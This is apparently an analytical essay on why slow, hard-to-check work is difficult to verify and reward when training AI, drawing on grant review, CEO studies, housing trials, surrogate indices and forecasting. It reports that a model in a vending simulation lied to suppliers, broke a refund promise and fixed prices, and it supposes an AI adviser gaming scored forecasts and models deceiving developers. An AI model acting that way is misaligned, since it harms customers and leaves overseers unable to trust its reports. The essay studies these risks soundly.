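In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how much alignment research people could safely delegate to AI. He distinguishes empirical work, which tests ideas by experimenting on AI systems, from conceptual work, such as reasoning about how a future system might come to deceive its developers. Scientists have long experience of evaluating experiments. Conceptual work is harder to evaluate because often no experiment or formal method, such as mathematical proof, can settle a dispute.

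Carlsmith suggests automating the empirical work first and using it to get better at evaluating the conceptual work. For example, researchers might develop a way for AI systems to help people find flaws in arguments, and test it on questions whose answers are known. They could also study how a model produces its work, because good evidence that it is trying to be honest would be a reason to trust its argument even if nobody could check every step.

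The empirical work depends on conceptual judgments too, which is a serious difficulty. An experiment can show that a training method makes today's models less deceptive on a benchmark. Researchers can't test whether the method will work on much more capable models, which don't exist yet and might recognize the benchmark. Similarly, a method for finding flaws in arguments may work on questions with known answers but fail on the ones researchers need it for. The most important errors would then be the ones Bowkis and colleagues worry about, which human reviewers tend to miss.

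Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster to predict the faults of each generation of models from information about earlier generations. Developers could compare its past forecasts with what happened, so they could check some conceptual claims one generation later. But this wouldn't help with a fault that first appears in a system too powerful to correct.

Carlsmith's distinction therefore works well for individual results but less well for the conclusion that a system is safe, because that conclusion depends on an argument that combines many results, and people have to judge that argument.

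### Choosing what to study

Funding agencies choose research directions by asking experts to score proposals. *Big names or big ideas* (Danielle Li and Leila Agha, 2015) compared these scores with the results of more than 130,000 projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Projects with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer later patents, even after accounting for the applicants' track records. The reviewers could evidently predict, to some extent, which projects would succeed.

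However, that may not be enough to choose between two strong proposals. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 projects whose scores put them in roughly the top fifth, and found that the scores predicted grant productivity poorly. Both findings can be true, because a weak relationship can be clear across 130,000 projects and still be little help in predicting which of two will do better. Both studies cover only funded projects, so they can't show how well reviewers rejected hopeless ones.

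Reviewers may not even agree on how good a research proposal is. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications, using a process modelled on the NIH's own, and found essentially no agreement on the quality of a given application. All the applications were good enough to have eventually received funding, which makes them hard to tell apart, but funding panels face the same difficulty when most applications are strong.

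The outcome of a research direction can take decades to appear. In *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008) studied treatments with highly cited clinical research and found a median of 24 years between the first description of a treatment and the earliest such study. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) found in *Bias against novelty in science* that papers combining earlier work in new ways were more likely than others to become very highly cited eventually, but less likely to be so in the first few years. Using early citations to reward a model for choosing good topics would therefore tend to discourage novelty.

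Ma argues that novelty and significance often take less effort to assess than validity, because a reviewer who knows the field can form a first impression from an abstract. Forming that impression does take little effort, but the grant studies suggest that such impressions are not very reliable, at least when experts have to choose among good proposals.

### Is the most valuable research the hardest to check?

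A problem can be extremely hard and important and still have a solution that is quick to check. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and it carries a million-dollar prize, yet checking the proof took about a day. The research most worth delegating is therefore not always the hardest to check. If it were, the proposal to reward only verifiable work would do science great harm.

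In another example from applied research, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours of automated trials, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score for good behaviour to 65%, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The score covers only the ten faults in the study, but reducing them in a commercial model is plainly worth money.

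In both cases, though, people had already done the part that is hard to check. Bernhard Riemann posed his question in 1859, and later mathematicians established why the answer mattered. Chen and colleagues chose the ten faults and how to measure them. They also compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own approach, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests agents may not need help choosing a method, but it doesn't show that they can choose a worthwhile problem.

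Checking that a proof is correct also establishes only part of its value. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, considers the proof of the Riemann hypothesis very likely correct but says that no human understands it yet (ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*). Before awarding its prize, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Fields medallist Terence Tao argues that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. If a proof is valuable mainly for the new ideas it gives other mathematicians, its value may take years to become clear, however quickly it can be checked in Lean.

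OpenAI's manuscripts may include an early example of AI choosing its own questions. Some of the questions are so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspect the model came up with them, according to Infobae. OpenAI didn't answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)). He judged them quickly, but he could be wrong about the other 23, and finding out might take decades.

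The claim is therefore wrong about many answers but much more plausible about the choice of questions. A developer could reward AI for solving problems that people have chosen and stated precisely. How much value this loses depends on how much better AI would be than people at choosing problems. The record of grant review suggests that people's choices leave plenty of room for improvement, but it also means they would struggle to recognize a better choice from an AI.

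## Management: slow results with many causes

Managers, like scientists choosing what to study, make decisions whose results may take years to appear. A firm that opens a factory will eventually see its profits rise or fall, but by then the economy, its competitors and its other decisions will also have affected those profits. This delay and the difficulty of isolating one decision's effect may help explain why executives score low on the RL Feasibility Index.

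### How long poor judgment stays hidden

In the 1950s Elliott Jaques, a psychoanalyst advising the British manufacturer Glacier Metal, proposed grading jobs by how long an employee could keep using slightly poor judgment before a superior would notice. He called this the time-span of discretion. The firm had recurring disputes over pay differences, and Jaques thought pay should depend on how much judgment a job requires. He used the time-span because he couldn't measure judgment directly.

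*Measurement of Responsibility* (Laner, Grossman and Baker, 1969) describes how this works for a clerk who checks invoices. The analyst asks the manager whether one invoice a day would be too slow, then whether a thousand would be possible, and narrows the range until they reach the 30 to 35 that the manager expects. A clerk who checks 28 or 29 a day will be 10 to 20 invoices behind after two weeks. The manager may need up to two more weeks to be sure that something is wrong, so the time-span is about four working weeks.

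Jaques later simplified the method. For a job with several tasks running at once, the analyst finds the longest task and counts the time from its assignment to its planned completion. Jaques found that one plant manager had tasks of two, three and five years, so the job's span was five years. In one national organization, he found spans ranging from a day to ten years.

Such figures give an imperfect estimate of the delay for every job in an organization. A manager can recheck a single invoice the same day, so four weeks is the time needed to judge the clerk, not the invoice. For senior jobs, the simplified method probably underestimates the delay. A plant manager may finish a new production line on schedule, and the firm may discover only years later that it was a bad investment.

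Jaques also claimed that people in jobs with the same time-span name about the same pay as fair, even when the jobs otherwise differ greatly. If pay does rise with time-span, weighting tasks by wages gives more weight to work that is slow to check. GO Society, which promotes Jaques's ideas, summarizes a thesis that found a correlation of 0.96 between time-span and actual pay at two workplaces. But time-span and pay both tend to rise with rank, so the correlation doesn't show that people are paid more because their work takes longer to judge. *Level of work and felt fair pay* (Carraher and Chait, 1999), an independent test, found that the amount of work predicted actual pay among 152 public employees, and that their views of fair pay were stable over three months.

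Laner and colleagues tried the method for 18 months in factories around San Francisco and found it unreliable for lower-level jobs. Competent analysts measured different spans for the same job, and wage earners whose jobs had the same span disagreed considerably about fair pay. Glacier's own workers refused to let the firm use the method to set their wages, even as a trial. Analysts agreed more about senior jobs, but could easily miss the longest task. In the running of a plant, Laner and colleagues found no task longer than a year and a half, so an analyst who overlooked the plant manager's occasional five-year projects would underestimate the span by at least 70%.

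### Rewarding only some of a manager's duties

Some of a manager's duties are also easier to measure than others. A store manager's sales figures arrive every day, but nobody has a good measure of how well the manager trains the staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that in such cases a firm can do best by paying no bonus, even for a duty it can measure perfectly.

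Suppose the store manager will work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and will divide those hours however the owner asks. Sales and training are both essential, so let the store's weekly profit before the manager's pay be $5 × (hours on sales) × (hours on training). The store earns the most, $2,000, when the manager splits the hours evenly. The owner then offers a bonus for sales, and the manager works longer.

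| Manager's response | Hours on sales | Hours on training | Weekly profit before pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 20 | 20 | $2,000 |
| Shifts some effort to sales | 34 | 10 | $1,700 |
| Shifts all effort to sales | 45 | 0 | $0 |

In both cases with a bonus, the manager gives the measured duty more attention, but the store earns less. In the simplest version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an hour on either duty is equally tiring, so even a small bonus leads to the result in the last row. Real managers would probably respond less sharply.

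The result depends on people being willing to do some work without a bonus and on their duties competing for their attention. If training staff made selling easier, a sales bonus could encourage both. A firm can also divide the duties. In a version of their model with two workers, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that one should get strong incentives and the tasks that are easiest to measure, and the other should get the remaining tasks.

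In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmstrom (2018) gives the example of Wells Fargo, a US bank that measured its branch managers daily on how many products they sold to existing customers. As the targets rose, some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The fake accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and badly damaged its reputation.

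A developer who rewards AI only on verifiable work may therefore have to leave a measurable duty unrewarded because it competes with one that nobody can measure. An AI system trained to raise a store's sales might learn to neglect the staff. This problem may be easier to avoid with AI than with a person, because a developer can give the sales analysis to one system and leave staff training to people. But that only helps if the duties can be separated, and coordinating them is a large part of a manager's job.

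### How much of a firm's performance is due to its chief executive?

A firm's total profit reflects all of a chief executive's duties, but also much that the chief executive didn't do. Researchers have tried to separate the chief executive's effect from the rest by comparing many firms over many years. They first estimate how much of the variation in profitability comes from the year, the industry and the firm's usual performance. They then attribute to chief executives the remaining differences that coincide with their time in office.

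Most estimates of this "CEO effect" are near 15% of the variation, according to *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017), but others are much higher. *Do CEOs actually matter?* (Diamond, 2026) cites Alison Mackey's estimate of 29% for American companies. Hambrick and Quigley (2014) found about 38% with a method they designed to account better for each firm's circumstances, according to Eagle Talon Partners' *The CEO Effect on Firm Performance*. *The “CEO in context” technique revisited* (Keller, Glaum and colleagues, 2023) applied that method to a much larger sample and again found a large effect.

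Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that most of the measured effect of chief executives on profitability could be luck. He found that they accounted for 17.7% of the variation in profitability, then replaced every firm's profitability with random numbers and repeated the calculation. The method still attributed 13.3% of the variation to chief executives. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% could clearly be distinguished from chance.

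The method finds an effect in random numbers because few chief executives stay long enough for good and bad years to cancel out. In Quigley and Graffin's version of the data, 3,627 chief executives led 1,399 firms over 20,348 firm-years. The method fits one extra number for each chief executive after a firm's first, or 2,228 in all. Fitting that many numbers to random data should explain about 11% of the variation (2,228/20,348). Quigley and Graffin's simulations gave 11.0%.

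Quigley and Graffin object that Fitza subtracted too much. His simulated data contained only noise, whereas the year, industry, firm and chief executive explain about half the variation in the real data. Luck should therefore inflate the real estimate by only about half as much. A standard correction for the number of fitted values reduces Quigley and Graffin's estimate of the chief executive effect from 18.0% to 13.0%, and the estimate from random data to zero. Using a statistical method better suited to chief executives grouped within firms, they get 21.8% for the real data and 0.1% for the random data.

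Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about luck, the effect is almost indistinguishable from chance whichever method is used. For example, luck can last from one year to the next. A rival's bankruptcy may give a firm several good years in a row, and its chief executive will probably get the credit. Quigley and Graffin's objection to the original subtraction is convincing, but drawing new random numbers each year can't rule out this kind of luck.

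Even if Quigley and Graffin are right, a firm's profits are a poor check on one chief executive. Their second method estimates the variance between chief executives at 13.7 and the unexplained variance from year to year at 32.0. Suppose that luck is independent each year, both quantities follow a bell curve, and the board knows exactly how the firm would do under an average chief executive. If the board judges its own chief executive to be above or below average from n years of profits, then

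chance of being right = 1/2 + arcsin(√(13.7 / (13.7 + 32.0/n))) / π

The board would be right about 68% of the time after one year and 81% after five. It would need about 22 years to reach the invented firm's 90% cut-off for reliability, and longer if luck lasted several years.

Researchers can also separate skill from luck by studying changes of chief executive. In *CEOs and Firm Performance*, Koren, Orban and colleagues (2025) used records of all Hungarian firms from 1992 to 2022. They compared real changes with fake ones assigned at random to firms whose leadership hadn't changed, to subtract the differences that luck alone produces. A better chief executive raised performance by 3%, and a worse one reduced it by 2%. But they assume that owners make the strategic decisions, so these figures measure how well chief executives ran operations and provide little evidence about strategy.

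### Testing management with randomized trials

A trial can account for luck by randomly choosing which firms get a new way of managing and comparing them with the rest. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports such a trial at 20 plants belonging to 17 large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant, then four more months helping 14 of them adopt better practices, such as recording defects and tracking stock. The other six plants were the comparison group.

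Productivity rose by 17% in the first year at the plants that got the full treatment. Bloom and colleagues estimated that this was worth about $300,000 a year to each plant, compared with roughly $250,000 for the consulting at market prices. Firms apparently hadn't adopted the practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Some owners hadn't heard of the practices, and others didn't believe they would be profitable.

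The check therefore worked, but it took more than a year and required comparison plants. It also tested practices that many plants can adopt, whereas a firm deciding whether to buy a particular rival can't assign the opposite decision to a group of comparable firms. Governments run similar trials of public programs, but they have no comparison group for policies that they can adopt only once.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested AI advice in a similar way in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024). They gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp and followed the businesses for several months. On average, the adviser had no clear effect on revenue or profit. But owners who had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with it, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

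GPT-4 is several generations old, so the trial is a poor guide to what today's systems would achieve, but it is more useful as evidence about checking. The struggling owners kept using advice that on average made their businesses worse, and a single owner who had a bad month couldn't tell whether the advice was the cause. The researchers could detect the harm only because they had hundreds of businesses and a comparison group.

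### Simulated businesses and a real shop

A simulation can remove the delay. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced in 2025, an AI system runs an imaginary vending machine. It orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and its score is the value of the money and goods it has at the end. The best model in the original study turned $500 into about $2,200 on average, though its results varied greatly between runs. One person who tried it finished with $844.

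The second version simulates a year and scores the final bank balance. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000, compared with about $5,500 for the previous leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs thought a good strategy could make about $63,000.

Simulation also makes attribution much easier. A developer can start two systems with the same machine and the same $500, repeat the year many times, and compare their average profits, which a board cannot do with two chief executives. However, the score depends on the designer's assumptions about how customers and suppliers behave, and it leaves out anything that would happen after the last simulated day.

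Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximize its balance. The model promised a customer a refund but decided not to send it, lied to suppliers to get better prices, and, in a version of the test with several competing machines, agreed with its rivals to keep prices high. All of this helped its score. A real business that did the same might lose customers or face prosecution for price-fixing, perhaps years after it had recorded the profit.

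Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried a real shop. In Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop lost money. Employees talked Claude into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. The simulation had no customers who enjoyed testing the shopkeeper's limits, though few ordinary shops have as many as this one did.

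In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop rarely had a losing week. Staff could still persuade the system to consider bad or even illegal deals, and a similar machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom lost more than $1,000 after reporters talked it into giving things away. Anthropic had switched to newer models, provided better tools for tracking costs and customers, and added a second AI system as the shop's chief executive. Anthropic judged that stricter procedures had helped a good deal and that the chief executive had helped little. But with so many changes at one small business, nobody could tell from the profits alone which had worked.

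## Public policy: evaluations that take years

Governments can often use a randomized trial to separate a program's effect from luck, as researchers did at the textile plants near Mumbai. Delay is harder to avoid, because much housing, school and training policy aims to improve how people's lives turn out, and that can take decades to observe.

### A trial with two verdicts

In 1994 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) launched Moving to Opportunity, an experiment to test whether poor families do better in less poor neighborhoods. Over four years it enrolled 4,604 families with children who lived in public housing in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. HUD randomly assigned each family to one of three groups. The first could get help finding a home and a voucher towards private rent, but for the first year the voucher was valid only in areas with a poverty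 rate below 10%. The second could get an ordinary voucher with no such limit. The third got no voucher but could stay in public housing.

HUD's *Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing Demonstration Final Impacts Evaluation* (2011) came out 17 years after the experiment began. The moves improved adults' health and families' safety, but researchers found no significant effect on the earnings of adults or older teenagers. Abt Global, a research firm, notes that the interim and final evaluations found no large effects on work or education, which disappointed many researchers and policymakers.

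*The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2015) then linked the families to tax records up to 2012, when many of the younger children had reached their mid-twenties.

| Source of the verdict | Years since families joined | Effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Interim evaluation | 4–7 | No large effect |
| Final evaluation | 10–15 | No large effect |
| Tax records up to 2012 | 14–18 | A clear gain for children under 13 at the start, but none for older children or adults |

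Among children under 13 at the start, those whose families could get the restricted voucher earned $1,624 a year more in their mid-twenties than the control group. Only 48% of these children moved with the voucher, so Chetty and colleagues estimated that those who did gained $3,477 a year, or 31% of the control group's average income. Children aged 13 to 18 at the start earned $967 a year less if their families could get the voucher, though most of the differences for this age group could be due to chance. One possible reason is that moving disrupts teenagers' friendships and they have few years of childhood left in which to benefit.

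The two age groups contributed about equally to the earnings data, so averaging them would give a gain of only about $330 a year, which is easy to miss. Chetty and colleagues also found no effect when they used only data up to 2008 and didn't divide the children by age. The earlier researchers had not made a mistake, since most of the children who benefited were still too young to have much of a career.

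Dividing people into subgroups after a trial is risky because some differences will appear by luck. With 20 independent comparisons, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem significant at the usual 5% level. But Chetty and colleagues had predicted the age pattern from a separate study of more than five million families, and the gains for younger children remained significant after adjusting for the other subgroups researchers had tried, so the later finding is fairly secure for people in their twenties. If the gain lasts, the extra taxes these children pay will cover the extra cost of vouchers over public housing, and a government that relied on the final evaluation might have rejected a program that pays for itself.

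### What trials cost, and where nobody can run one

A trial's cost depends heavily on how many people it needs. In the late 1980s, several Californian counties tested GAIN, a program that helped welfare recipients find work, and researchers later obtained nine years of employment records. In Riverside County, where 5,445 people took part, GAIN raised average quarterly earnings by an estimated $249, with a 95% interval of about $84 to $414. Halving the width of that interval would have required about four times as many people.

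Following people for years is cheaper when the government already keeps the records. Chetty and colleagues used tax returns to learn what children from the Moving to Opportunity experiment earned in their twenties, without interviewing anyone. These later results therefore added little to the cost of the original experiment, but they could not have been produced in 2000 at any cost, because they depended on earnings from later years.

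Whether a trial counts as expensive also depends on what it is compared with. To use invented figures, suppose an analyst spends $10,000 worth of time designing a housing program, a ten-year trial of it costs $30 million, and the program itself would cost $1 billion a year. The trial costs 3,000 times as much as the analyst's work, but only 3% of one year's spending on the program, which a government might gladly pay. But a developer could not use such trials to reward an AI system for designing good programs, because every new design would need its own trial and the results would arrive many generations of models later.

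Some of the most important decisions can't be tested in a trial. A central bank sets one interest rate for the whole economy, so there is no comparison group. A country can't adopt a new constitution for a random half of its citizens, and no government could justify starting wars at random to study their effects. Researchers can compare countries that made different choices, but those countries usually differed beforehand, often in ways that led to the choice. They can also run trials on small parts of such decisions. For example, a central bank could test which wording of an announcement people understand best, but that wouldn't show whether it should raise the rate.

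### Predicting the long-run effect from early results

When a trial is possible but slow, researchers can try to predict its long-run result from early measures. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several such measures into a single prediction. In one of the paper's examples, a school authority wants to know whether smaller classes will help more pupils graduate from high school, but has to decide before the pupils are old enough to graduate. To predict the effect, it needs two sets of data.

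| Data | Class size | Test scores | Graduation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of smaller classes | Known | Known | Not yet known |
| Records of older pupils | Not recorded | Known | Known |

The authority first uses the older records to estimate how graduation depends on test scores. Suppose each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.4 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a 0.6 point higher chance. The authority then uses these numbers to predict the chance of graduating for every pupil in the trial. This prediction is the surrogate index. Finally, it compares the average prediction for small classes with the average for large ones. If small classes raised mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, then

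predicted effect = 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8 percentage points

The method relies on three assumptions. One is that pupils in small and large classes were comparable to begin with, which random assignment ensures. Another is that scores predict graduation equally well in both sets of data. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog suggests more caution about this when, for instance, the trial took place in Guatemala and the older records come from Mexico.

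The third assumption, called surrogacy, is the hardest to defend. It requires that smaller classes affect graduation only through the test scores. More exactly, among pupils with the same scores and background, knowing who had been in a small class must not help predict who graduates. The assumption would fail if small classes also taught pupils to persevere, which might help them graduate without raising their scores. Adding more early measures makes such a failure less likely, because each can capture a different way the policy works.

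Surrogacy can also fail when the records omit a cause of both the surrogate and the long-term outcome. For example, pupils with high scores may tend to have supportive parents, who also help them graduate. The analyst would then attribute the parents' effect on graduation to the scores. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such unrecorded causes can lead to overestimates of long-term effects.

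Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, whose long-run effect was already known. They treated Riverside as the trial and set aside its later results. They used records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments related to employment over the full nine years. In Riverside, GAIN had actually raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over those nine years.

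| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Predicted nine-year effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The effect later faded, so assuming that the first six quarters' effect would last would have given an estimate almost twice the true figure. The surrogate index, using the same six quarters, came within 0.3 points of the true figure and would have saved seven and a half years of waiting.

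This test favored the method, though, because the first six quarters are part of the nine-year average and early employment is an obvious guide to later employment. Athey and colleagues also knew the true answer, so they could tell that six quarters were enough and one was not. They tested the assumption that Riverside was comparable with the other counties and rejected it, although the estimated difference was only about one percentage point. When they dropped the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data were consistent with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. The precise prediction therefore depends on an assumption that most users of the method won't be able to check.

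Athey and colleagues propose building a public library of indices that have matched the long-run results of several past trials. That would help with policies that resemble earlier ones. Firms can build such a record much faster. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), the index matched Netflix's two-month results about 95% of the time, but relying on it would have meant approving only 65% of the changes those results supported.

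Moving to Opportunity might have been harder to evaluate early than GAIN. Earlier studies had found little short-term benefit for young boys, yet boys whose families were offered the restricted voucher did better as adults. An index built on those short-term measures could have missed the improvement.

### When a policy targets the early measures

Suppose the school authority now asks for teaching methods that raise the index. One school drills its pupils on past papers, and their scores rise by 5 points in mathematics and 3 in reading. The index again predicts that 3.8% more of them will graduate. But if the pupils have learned only how to take those two tests, the graduation rate may not change. In the older records, pupils with high scores graduated more often because most of them knew the subject.

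Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks on informative advertisements may predict purchases, but a misleading advertisement can attract clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Measuring how long people stay on the website as well as clicks should reduce the error, since many of the uninterested people will leave at once. However, a designer who knows about both measures can find ways to raise both.

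An early measure can still predict later results when a policy aims at it. Riverside urged GAIN participants to take any job they could find, which was bound to favor early employment, yet the prediction from the first six quarters was close. The risk of a misleading prediction is greater when someone tries many policies and keeps the one with the highest index. Training an AI system to raise the index would be such a search, with the same risk as training a model to pass software tests.

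The authority can't detect the problem from the two sets of data, because neither includes both the policy and the long-run outcome. It would discover the problem only when the pupils were old enough to graduate. Past successes offer limited reassurance unless the earlier policies were chosen through a similar search for a high index.

### Scoring forecasts

One part of policy judgment can get a clear verdict within months. Before recommending anything, an adviser has to judge what is likely to happen, such as whether a bill will pass or a ceasefire will hold. If the adviser states a probability, anyone can score it later. A common method is the Brier score:

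Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an adviser gives a bill a 70% chance and it passes, the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If it fails, the score is 0.49. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

This rule rewards honesty. An adviser who believes the chance is 70% can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming 90% to sound more confident would worsen the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. A single result proves little, because an event correctly given a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. Judging an adviser reliably therefore takes many questions.

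The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts, on average, predicted no better than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. But in 2015 Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues reported that the best forecasters, called superforecasters, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Even 300 days is much shorter than the time it took to learn whether the housing vouchers had worked.

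AI systems have recently caught up with good human forecasters on short-range questions. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team was behind by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025 it had been behind by 20 points.

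The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared the latest AI systems with human forecasts it had collected in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is fair, and the institute acknowledges the limitation. The Metaculus results are stronger evidence because people and AI systems answered the same questions in the same season.

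Forecasting also suits AI training unusually well. A developer can use old questions whose answers are already known, without waiting for new events, and can score any number of attempts against the same outcome. But the model must not have seen the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which reviews 11 analyses by Metaculus, treats several claims that AI had matched superforecasters as unreliable because those claims relied on old questions, where information about the outcome can leak into the model's training data or search results.

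### From a forecast to a recommendation

An adviser's good record on short-range questions is a reason to trust their probabilities on similar questions over similar periods. Making a recommendation also requires knowing how the outcome would differ under each option.

Suppose a forecaster predicts that if the central bank raises interest rates in spring, inflation will be high in summer. The prediction may well be accurate, because central banks tend to raise rates when they expect inflation. But someone who took it as advice would wrongly conclude that higher rates cause inflation. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* makes the same point about elections and the economy. It also reports that AI systems tested by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary ones.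 Newer systems may have improved, but the experts interviewed thought they were still worse than top superforecasters.

A forecast of a policy's effects can be scored only if the government adopts that policy. An adviser who wants the government to reject a policy can therefore exaggerate its dangers, and if the government takes the advice, nobody will find out. An AI adviser trained on its scored forecasts could do the same, because its reward would never depend on its claims about rejected policies.

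The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer strategy game. As with the simulated vending machine, researchers can return to the same starting point, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Failing at these forecasts would be a reason to doubt a system's advice elsewhere, but success wouldn't show that it understands how real governments and economies behave.

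Short-range accuracy may also be a poor guide to long-range accuracy. The Metaculus Cup tests forecasts only about four months ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 tournament on long-term risks to humanity. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, so those results give no reason to prefer either group's forecasts for the rest of the century.

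Even on questions that resolve within a year, forecasters with a good general record may be less reliable on an unusual subject. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar prize problems that year. A 5% event happens one time in twenty, so this case alone proves little, but Astral Codex Ten notes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Policymakers may most want advice about developments with few precedents, where a record on ordinary questions is least informative.

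Even perfect forecasts for every option wouldn't settle which one to choose. If the estimates from Moving to Opportunity are right, a family that moves may raise the future earnings of its six-year-old and lower those of its fifteen-year-old, and someone still has to decide whether the gain justifies the loss.

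## Ethical judgment: work with no agreed outcome to check

Even if that family knew from a perfect trial exactly how a move would affect each child, the parents could still disagree about whether to go. One might care most about the total gain, while the other thinks it wrong to help one child at the other's expense. Neither has the facts wrong, so a longer or larger trial wouldn't settle their disagreement.

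A drug trial or a chief executive's strategy can take years to judge, but people broadly agree on what they are waiting to see. The parents disagree about what would make an answer right. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) contrasts such disputes with one between two dermatologists over whether a mole is cancerous, which a biopsy can settle. It is also hard to find a reliable expert to defer to. The philosopher Cholbi argues that what makes someone a moral expert depends on moral theory, so people who disagree about ethics may also disagree about whom to trust.

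Many ethical questions have widely agreed answers. For example, nearly everyone thinks a surgeon shouldn't take a patient's kidney without asking, so a reviewer can confidently reject advice to the contrary. Contested questions are harder to check, and they are often the ones people want advice on.

### Which parts people can check

Even a contested judgment has parts that people can check. Schuster and Kilov give the example of whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on the waiting list for a donor organ. An AI adviser's answer might contain all of the following.

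| Part of the answer | Possible check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that such patients survive less long after a transplant | Medical records | Whether expected survival should decide who gets an organ |
| The same treatment for similar patients | Reword the case and ask again | Whether the treatment is fair |
| A list of relevant considerations | Compare it with a list by experts | How much each consideration should count |
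| A verdict that the patient should move down the list | None that everyone accepts | |

Consistency is especially easy to check in an AI system because a developer can put the same case to it in hundreds of wordings, and it can answer each one with no memory of its earlier answers. Some faults are obvious even without a theory of ethics. Schuster and Kilov describe Delphi, an early system trained on ordinary people's moral judgments, which classed genocide as wrong but genocide that creates jobs as okay.

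It is hard to check whether a system notices the morally relevant facts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 evaluations of language models' ethical competence and found that almost all of them used short cases in which someone had already picked out those facts. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. A system working from a hospital's records would have to find the ethical problem itself.

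### How far experts agree

A developer might use experts' verdict in place of the missing test if experts agreed about contested cases. Bourget and Chalmers put 100 philosophical questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. Schuster and Kilov cite the resulting paper, *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023), as evidence that philosophers disagree widely about particular moral judgments, general principles and the nature of morality. The respondents came mainly from North America, Europe and Australasia, according to Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe*, so a more representative sample might have disagreed even more.

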